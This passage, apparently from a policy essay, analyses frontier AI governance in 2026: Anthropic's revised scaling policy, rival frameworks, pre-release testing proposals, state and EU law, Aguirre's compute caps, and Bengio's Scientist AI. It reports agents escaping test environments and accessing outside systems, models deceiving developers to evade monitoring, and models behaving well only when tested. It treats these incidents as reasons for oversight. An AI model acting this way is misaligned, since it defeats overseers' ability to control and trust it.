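On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Earlier versions had committed the company to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the stricter measures "unilaterally".

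The difference is clearest at the threshold for AI that could dramatically speed up research. The industry-wide recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that even state-backed hackers could not steal the model, that insiders up to the chief executive could not misuse it, and that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. In its own plan, Anthropic mostly commits to doing work rather than achieving that result. It plans to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess its models' alignment, and publish its findings.

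Some promises to delay survive in an appendix. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
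| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and cannot make that argument | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the other two, though it is not in the appendix. It describes the most likely situation, and the one in which the old promise would have mattered most. The first row matches what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead".

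Anthropic may still go ahead when it thinks the risk from the industry as a whole is high, if it argues that its own models add little to that risk. It must then explain its reasoning and its position relative to competitors, and both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the argument plays a major part in the decision. This partly answers the earlier puzzle about a company that is dangerous but safer than its rivals. The policy sets a procedure for the decision, but no level of risk at which Anthropic must not go ahead.

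Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: the tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a threshold had been crossed, Washington had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for the highest levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by writing weaker definitions of ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

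Anthropic also repeated its objection to pausing alone, which is that the least careful developers would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Gan's model of three racing companies gives some reason to doubt this, since the risk fell even when only one company held back. But the model does not include the case Anthropic fears most, in which the company that slows down is the safest of the three.

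Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. Dismissing all such promises goes too far, since Anthropic did build the ASL-3 safeguards it had promised. But the charge that it broke its commitments is mostly right, even though Anthropic always called the policy a living document and announced the change openly. It was already obvious in 2023 that rivals might not stop, and a promise to pause regardless of them was valuable only because it would hold if they carried on. By Anthropic's own account that situation had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

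In April Anthropic added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, which every company is free to do without a policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability in one of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first judged that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk and publicly announced it.

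Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" in similar areas and adds harmful manipulation. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model, and for some models that could speed up AI research, it also reviews large internal uses. The February 2025 version warned that whether DeepMind followed the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar rules.

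Anthropic's revision therefore brought it closer to its two main rivals, whose rules already allowed for competition. Each of the three companies can now cite the others as a reason to go ahead. The details of the rules still matter, because OpenAI's agents escaped during testing and a rule that takes effect only at public release would have come too late.

### A threshold reached in November

Anthropic's threshold for automated research was first seriously tested in the autumn of 2026. One way to reach it is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement in AI capabilities as two years would have before. The August report estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the private figures, calculated that they implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed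 that the risk of catastrophe was low but considered it plausible that the July models had already reached the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they had not.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic then changed its position in documents for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it might be about to reach the threshold. On 10 November it said it had reached the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". According to the previous day's system card, its newest released model had not met the threshold by itself, though Anthropic was uncertain about this.

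Acting on a forecast was the cautious choice, because by the time faster progress shows up in test scores, the research behind it is already done. But outsiders cannot check the forecast, since Anthropic withheld much of the evidence, saying it could help other developers go faster. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop, whereas under the 2025 policy it would have needed the required safeguards in place before continuing. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications", and at this level it plans the records, security projects and assessments described above. These could be very useful, particularly if they reveal an AI system interfering with the training of its successor.

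Companies have slowed down more in response to incidents than because they reached a threshold. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after their AI agents' misconduct in 2026. That is better than ignoring the incidents, but if-then commitments are meant to make companies act before something goes wrong.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark, MIRI's president Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon,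 who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers' charges include dropping the promise to pause and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

Amodei had answered similar criticism from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin in October. In his reply, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the revision as necessary flexibility and conceded that Anthropic had handled some other matters badly. He listed things the company had done for safety at a commercial cost, such as supporting California's AI law, filtering biological questions very strictly and delaying its Mythos model. He also argued that a company has far more influence on the industry's standards when it is at the frontier.

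The statement is unfair in saying that Anthropic "quietly weakened" its safety pledges, because the company published the February change with a long explanation. Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up some money for safety, but not that it would give up its place at the frontier. His argument about influence is a reason never to give up that place.

### What a conditional promise is worth

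A promise to stop if others do has some value, because in the assurance game described earlier it tells the other developer what to expect. But suppose three companies each promise to delay until their models are safe, on condition that the other two can show that their own risks are contained. If all three can show this, they all keep to the standard. If one can't, the other two are released from their promises. If none can, all three can race without breaking their promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

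Anthropic could strengthen its promise to delay and still protect itself against careless rivals. It now has to delay only when there is clear evidence that nobody else is close, or strong evidence that every competitor is careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It could instead agree to stop unless it can show an outside judge that a particular, less careful rival is about to catch up. Irving's trial pause, in which the company stops first, would go further.

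The policy currently requires safeguards before the next step where one company can afford them, as with the filters against biological weapons. For AI that speeds up its own development, it obliges Anthropic to investigate and publish, but the company still decides whether to continue. Anthropic thinks it would be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. If every developer had to pass the same test, none could use a rival's carelessness as a reason to skip it.

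## Government testing before release

A government can require safety tests that no company could impose on its rivals. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed in June 2026 that the US government do this, following the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. Frontier models would undergo technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short. Amodei's June proposal includes no pause, unlike Tegmark's "FDA for AI".

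### The aviation-style proposal

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*. The rules would cover any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 FLOP, about what GPT-4 took, and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to:

- test their models in four areas, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse
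- publish the results when they release a much more capable model, and report on their overall risks every six months
- give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted reports, and let the evaluator publish its disagreements
- protect their models from thieves, including insiders, and regularly test those defences
- report serious incidents within 15 days, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring

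A government agency could intervene if a developer skipped a required report or evaluation, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access. It could also intervene if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use.

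This is weaker than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA certifies the design. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer can release a model without outside approval. The evaluator reviews the developer's latest six-monthly report, and the agency acts once it finds a violation, so a dangerous model could be in public use for months before anyone stopped it. Anthropic offers these powers as options, and a legislature could choose stricter ones. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter rule in October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) says developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards.

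Before June, Anthropic had supported laws that only made developers disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, and that few policymakers would have accepted stricter rules. His experience with Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy had also made him distrust detailed lists of requirements. He thinks items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. Changing a law is also much harder than rewriting a company policy. Anthropic therefore wanted disclosure first, so that legislators could use the evidence to write better rules later. Amodei thinks that time came in 2026, when the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier AI could threaten banks and critical infrastructure.

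This was a reasonable position, but the same worry applies to the new proposal, because a law that names four risks could miss others. Anthropic expects the list to need changes, and Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, which would call for stricter rules.

### What existing rules require

By December 2026 the United States had no law that made a frontier model pass a safety test before release. The main rules and proposals compare as follows:

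| | Legal force | What developers must do | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Binding | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | None |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | Yes, within the EU |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Set up internal controls and outside audits | None |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | Run tests, publish results, admit an outside evaluator | After a violation |
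| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Pass an independent audit | Yes, but Cantwell has not settled how to enforce it |

California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, was the first of the state laws. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could lead to more than fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage, according to Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?*. Developers must publish a plan for managing such risks, update it every year, and publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. It applies to companies with over $500 million in revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*. That compute threshold is ten times Anthropic's. In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, a similar law with some additional requirements.

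These laws require developers to publish the company policies described earlier and keep them up to date. They mostly let companies decide what is safe enough, so a developer could publish a weak plan, follow it, and probably stay within the law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while the ones that passed matched what the industry was already doing. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right way to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

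In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a way to ease what is in effect the Collingridge dilemma. The law lets companies design their own precautions, gives officials ways to check the companies' claims, and produces evidence for later laws. But they also say California needs better independent evaluation and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. The GW Regulatory Studies Center points out that the three states may already be setting a national standard, since a developer would find it easier to follow the strictest common rules everywhere than to run separate systems.

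The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, 2026). The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act's incident-reporting rules have a gap because it defines a serious incident with finished products in mind rather than the models behind them. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident that developers might not have to report because it caused no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close the gap with guidelines that also cover serious cybersecurity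 breaches.

### The White House Accord

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name he now prefers for AI. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of control:

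1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that problems get fixed.

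The accord's first layer covers training as well as release. But the accord creates no legal duties and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled, but Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

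Trump does not seem eager to use that room. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A law that let officials block a model would probably count as robust, so Amodei's proposal will be hard to pass while Trump is president.

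The libertarian Cato Institute is friendlier to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) called a similar voluntary document from the White House and leading companies a positive step in many ways, but said it left questions unanswered. Voluntary rules are quick to adopt and easy to correct, but they are also easy to abandon, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its promise to pause.

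### Who would run the tests

In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator, a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA oversees American brokers, is funded by the industry and is supervised by a federal agency. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release to be tested for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would later be required to release a model in the United States. The White House was reportedly considering a similar plan.

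The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, NIST, accepts that such a body could work but raises several problems. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies paid credit-rating agencies to rate their products, and the crisis damaged public trust in the agencies. An AI evaluator that depends on AI companies for its income could have the same problem. Companies now decide release by release what evaluators may see, and most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be an attractive target for spies. Allied governments may hesitate to accept standards from a body that American companies pay for.

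The authors would have neutral funders pay for the standards that define "safe" and "tested", and let companies pay for shared testing equipment. Anthropic also suggests pooled funding, and would have the government assign highly rated evaluators at random in important cases so that developers could not pick the most lenient. These proposals address the conflict of interest well, but they do little about the shortage of people who can do the testing. Lorica, who is generally sceptical of new rules, doubts in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) that government agencies can hire enough experts. He would prefer a body like Underwriters Laboratories, which has long tested how products fail.

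Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, NIST would write the standards, and then government and outside experts would test models continuously. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that tests for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security staff, while outside testers could check whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape from tests. Penalties could be civil or criminal, but her office has left them for later negotiation.

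Bills in the House of Representatives rely more on private auditors. Under a bipartisan draft of June 2026, licensed organisations would audit large developers twice a year, and a developer that broke the safety rules could owe up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A full year of fines would total $365 million, about 1% of the $30 billion that OpenAI was reportedly trying to raise in September, so a company racing for the lead might simply pay. Fines that rise with global revenue, as Anthropic recommends, would be harder to ignore.

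Under the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward in July, licensed organisations would judge whether a developer's safety plan, if followed, would adequately reduce catastrophic risk. This outside review goes beyond what the state laws require. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers the bill the most promising federal proposal so far because it does not fix technical standards in law.

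Many of these proposals also raise the question of whether a federal law should override state laws. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londoño, 2026), which discusses Cantwell's framework, argues that a federal law can help consumers and companies only if it replaces the states' rules with a single set, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. That is a fair objection to fifty different laws, but the three state frontier laws so far are much alike. Anthropic would accept a federal override only if the federal law were at least as strict as Anthropic's own framework. The FRONTIER Act would displace all three state laws, and *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that if a court struck down the Act's transparency rules, its ban on state rules could survive, which would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

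Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, would reward safe development with the protection from state liability that the companies want. Models that matched the best safety practices for a given risk would be protected from state claims about that risk, giving careful developers an advantage over careless ones. Anthropic opposes any such protection. The plan could make it harder for people harmed by an approved model to get compensation.

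### Arguments about testing before release

A test is attractive mainly because it shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must produce evidence to pass an audit. Without a test, critics have to show that a model is dangerous, usually without access to it. Cantwell's framework shifts the burden fully. Anthropic's does so only in part, because the developer must publish evidence but the agency must still identify a violation and perhaps persuade a court.

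Whether a test deserves this much weight depends on how often it is wrong. In an invented example, 10 out of 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 8 of them but also fails 9 of the 90 safe ones. The test blocks 17 models and lets 83 through, of which 2 are dangerous. This cuts the share of released models that are dangerous from 10% to about 2.4%. But more than half of the blocked models are safe, so companies would often be right to complain, and a regulator under pressure might relax the test.

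A developer could also get a dangerous model approved by making superficial changes and submitting it again. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of passing, the model has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries. A regulator would need to ask what had changed, and not just run the test again. Even that would not help much if a model could recognise tests and behave well during them, a problem that aircraft inspectors do not face. According to a Council on Foreign Relations publication, there is "no settled science of frontier assessment", and a certificate may not hold for a system that changes afterwards.

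Big companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and they can help write the rules. Anthropic's thresholds address this by exempting smaller developers, but the exemption leaves a gap. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about an eighth of that in two years. It would then fall below the threshold while being just as dangerous. Anthropic suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities, which would require reliable tests of models from developers the rules do not yet cover.

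Howell (2026) argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. This is true of many ordinary harms. For example, a hospital regulator is better placed than an AI tester to judge a diagnostic tool. But no industry regulator would be responsible for a model that escaped from its developer.

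A power to block releases could also become a political weapon. Basu calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", so Anthropic has good reason to fear an agency that answers to Trump. Anthropic's framework would limit the agency to the listed violations, require equal treatment of equally capable models, and allow developers a fast appeal. In the strictest version, officials could never act on their own assessment of a model's risk. That protects companies from a hostile official, but it would also stop the government from acting on a danger that its own experts had found and every private evaluator had missed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists for this reason that the government keep the authority to act when private evaluators fail. To limit abuse while still letting officials act, Congress could give the agency a short emergency power that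 lapses unless a court confirms it.

The most serious objection is that danger can begin during testing, as it did with OpenAI's agents. Anthropic has also reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that a developer kept for its own use would not count as deployed. The EU's AI Act similarly exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market.

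Anthropic's framework partly covers internal use. Developers' risk reports would have to include any substantially riskier models that they used only internally, and evaluators could examine them. But the agency's main remedies are restrictions on release, which hardly matter to a company using a model to build the next one. Lorica thinks requiring tests before a developer uses a model that way is sensible in principle, but asks who would set the standard. Amodei's later principles for AI that improves AI address this use more directly.

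### Effect on the speed of development

Testing before release can screen models without slowing development. Suppose a developer finishes a model every three months and each one spends 30 days in review. The public gets each model a month later, but still gets a new one every three months. The developer can use each model internally as soon as it is finished, so work on the next one need not wait for the review.

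Testing would slow development if models often failed, or if passing took compute and staff away from capability research. Both are possible, particularly if regulators asked for strong evidence about loss of control, which nobody yet knows how to provide. But a government could not rely on tests to produce a particular delay, because easy tests might cause no delay and tests that nobody could pass would amount to a halt.

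Government testing therefore suits people who think most dangerous models need only a few more months of work before release. People who think alignment research needs several extra years would have to ask for additional measures.

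## Limiting AI to tools that people can control

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute would restrict what companies may build, whereas tests before release leave that choice to them. Aguirre (2023) argued in an essay that people should not build machines that surpass them. In the revised version of March 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, he proposed prohibiting superintelligence and putting very strict conditions on one kind of AI below that level, while letting companies continue to develop most other kinds.

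### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

The dangerous kind of AI combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. An autonomous system carries out long or complex tasks without much human supervision. A general system handles a wide range of tasks, including ones it wasn't specifically trained for. An intelligent system, in this sense, performs at the level of human experts.

People keep some control over an AI system that lacks autonomy, generality or high intelligence. A self-driving car acts on its own but only drives. A system that just answers questions needs a person to act on the answers, and a weak system is easier to stop. A system with all three properties has none of these limits. Aguirre compares a person in charge of a superintelligent system of this kind to a fern in charge of General Motors. Companies want this combination because it would let them replace workers outright.

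Aguirre thinks "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of the properties or has guaranteed limits on what it can do, could provide nearly everything people want from AI. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person, and it was trained with about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's generation could power 20 or 30 years of remarkable growth. Aguirre's claim is convincing for scientific problems with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, but less so for work that is mostly deciding what to do next, which he would leave to human experts with better tools. He admits that cures for diseases would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but thinks people can recover from a delay and might not recover from a catastrophe.

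### Caps, liability and tiers

Aguirre's plan would cap the total compute behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times his figure for GPT-4's training, and the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. The total includes any compute used to produce training data. A large model's compute therefore counts toward the total of any small model that learned from it, so a developer could not get under the cap by copying a large model into a smaller one.

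The speed limit is meant to stop AI from working much faster than people can follow. By Aguirre's estimate, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 needed about 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the limit itself, to solve certain puzzles at human speed. But the original GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10^15 to match the speed of human thought, so the limit would allow about 33,000 connected copies of it to run at that speed. The limit therefore restricts systems that reason at great length much more than efficient ones.

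Security features in the chips would help enforce both limits. Large clusters would need regular permission to keep running, and officials could check a chip's location by timing its replies. A chip that answers within two milliseconds can be at most 300 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. The US would first order companies to stop any training run above the cap, and could lift the order if other countries refused to join.

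Developers of systems with all three properties would also face strict liability, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they were careless. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence, including criminal ones in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or guaranteed to be controllable, or that it used less than a tenth of the compute allowed.

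Government oversight would increase with the number of properties:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three | No requirement | No requirement |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | No requirement | A safety case for some uses |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | A safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk, plus a kill switch that nobody can remove |
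| RT-4 | Above either compute cap | Prohibited | Prohibited |

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model in September 2026, illustrates how the tiers would apply now. *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes a version for law firms with improved performance on "end-to-end legal workflows". The model is clearly general, since Aguirre already counts GPT-4 as general, and he counts o3 as strong in intelligence. It also seems to qualify as autonomous, because his definition includes any system that people can easily get to do many-step tasks without much supervision. This would hold even if a firm checked every document, since checking does not change what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra therefore belongs in RT-3, or in RT-4 if its total compute exceeds 10^27 FLOP.

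To sell a model in RT-3, OpenAI would have to guarantee, among other things, that it was controllable and aligned with human values. Aguirre wants the guarantee to state a probability of failure and give a good reason to believe it. Engineers can prove that short programs have simple properties, such as an off-switch that works, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend such proofs to much larger systems. Nobody can yet give such a guarantee for a frontier model, so RT-3 is in practice a ban. In March 2025 the ban would have applied mostly to future systems, but now it would take products off the market. A plan meant to steer AI development would therefore begin by halting it at the frontier.

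### A cap that has to keep falling

Aguirre concedes that better algorithms could soon make his cap useless. If the algorithms behind the most capable models improved as fast as those for computer vision have, by a factor of about 2.5 a year, the cap he proposed in March 2025 would have to fall to about 2 × 10^26 FLOP by December 2026 to stay as strict. After five years it would have to be about 10^25 FLOP, half his figure for GPT-4.

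Aguirre answers that an international agency could keep lowering the cap. That would work for a while, but each reduction would affect more developers and smaller clusters of chips. So the objection holds against a permanent cap but is weaker against a temporary one, and Aguirre says the plan would buy "valuable time". He also says the cap would probably not prevent very disruptive AI below superintelligence unless it were quite low. The liability rules and tiers would have to prevent it, and they depend on being able to tell a tool from an agent.

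### How a tool becomes an agent

A program can turn a question-answering model into a simple agent by repeatedly prompting it for the action that would best achieve a goal, carrying out that action, and including the result in the next prompt. Whether this works depends mostly on the model's reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time, but at 99% it will succeed about 82% of the time. A developer can therefore make a model a much better agent just by making it more accurate.

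A little added code may not be enough for harder work. The legal software company Harvey adapted Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, to long legal tasks by training it further and improving the code around it. But Harvey is an outside company, and a developer that has published a model's weights cannot stop outsiders from adapting it this way.

Aguirre wrote his definitions to deal with this problem. A system counts as passive only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". This prevents a developer from selling an almost complete agent as a passive system. It also makes his test much less useful, because almost any model that is both general and expert would fail to qualify as passive. The test then depends on two properties instead of three, and the promising category of brilliant general advisers that cannot act is nearly empty.

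He suggests that developers could fill it by training models that are bad at planning or that avoid questions about what to do. Poor planning would make a model unsuitable for much scientific and technical work. A user could get around a model's avoidance of such questions by asking what would happen after each possible action and choosing the action with the best result. This is the strongest objection to the plan, and the replies in *Keep the Future Human* do not overcome it.

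### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio is trying to build a highly intelligent general system that has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this "Scientist AI" and appealed to the precautionary principle. Bengio then founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build it. The governments of Canada and Germany have given LawZero CAN$300 million, according to *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (The Korea Times, 2026).

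In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames the recent misconduct of AI agents on their training. Models first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Developers then train them by trial and error, rewarding them for finishing tasks and pleasing human raters. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any task, so a capable agent may behave as if it sought both, even though nobody asked it to.

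Scientist AI changes the training. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes its main part, the Predictor, which receives a statement and estimates the probability that it is true. The design works like this:

1. Software sorts the training data. Measurements and proofs count as facts, while nearly everything else becomes a record of who said what. The Predictor does not learn that red is the best colour, only that somebody said so.
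2. The Predictor learns to explain these records. If an author wrote that a drug works, one possible explanation is that it does, and the Predictor must estimate how likely that is.
3. Training scores the Predictor only against this fixed data, and never by what happens after it gives an answer. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly to be right. The training must never reward anything like this.
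4. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the chance of harm if it answers with the chance if it stays silent. If a recipe for a toxin had a 55% chance of working, and saying so had a 30% chance of causing a disaster, it would give no answer.

Safety that comes from training would be valuable because models may behave differently when someone is testing them. Researchers at LawZero found that existing language models could detect deliberate disturbances to their internal signals, often with perfect accuracy. Some developers use such disturbances in training, so a model might be able to tell training from real use.

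The main technical result came in July 2026. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, proved a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a chosen harm too far even with the guardrail on:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

All the Predictors that training might start from can be grouped by how well they score. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply a group's dangerous share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

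The dispute is about whether *C* and *R* in the inequality are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger many times in a coordinated way. If a plot had to get past 30 checks, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, the probability of all 30 failing would be 10^−30. But one false belief, such as that a certain chemical is harmless, could make every check fail together, and the proof does not cover this if the belief comes from gaps in the data. The researchers also expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards harmful results. That is plausible, but nobody has measured *C* in a working system, and they have not yet finished a method for sorting the training data.

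The proof is a reason to fund Scientist AI, but it is not enough to base a safety case on. It also leaves Aguirre's problem unsolved. A program could ask the Predictor how likely each of a thousand actions was to achieve a goal, then carry out the most promising one. The Predictor would still have no goals, but the whole system would be an agent, and Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees do not rule this out. They would write any such program in code that people can inspect and keep it behind the guardrail. This would be an improvement, because the goals would be visible instead of hidden in the model, but it would not stop someone who stole the Predictor from using it without the guardrail.

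LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says that Scientist AI will first be used to block harmful actions by other companies' models. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one part of a larger safety system that also needs independent checks. In this role, it would supervise agents rather than replace them. If it did so reliably, there would be less reason to prohibit agents.

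### Customers who want agents

A business that buys AI often wants finished work, and supervising each step uses up the time it hoped to save. Aguirre himself says developers stand to gain a share of the world's $100 trillion annual output. He argues that tools would still support an enormous industry, and cites economic models in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of a job but collapse once it can do nearly all of it. The risk to wages is a good reason for workers to vote for his plan, but it gives an employer little reason to buy a tool when a rival developer sells an agent.

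Strict liability would make agents more expensive, but it deters a company only up to the value of its assets. A developer worth $300 billion has no more to lose from a $10 trillion disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it. Personal penalties for executives would help, but Aguirre accepts that only regulation can prevent harm on this scale. Customers' demand for agents therefore makes voluntary limits very unlikely to last, though it does not prove that limits in general would fail.

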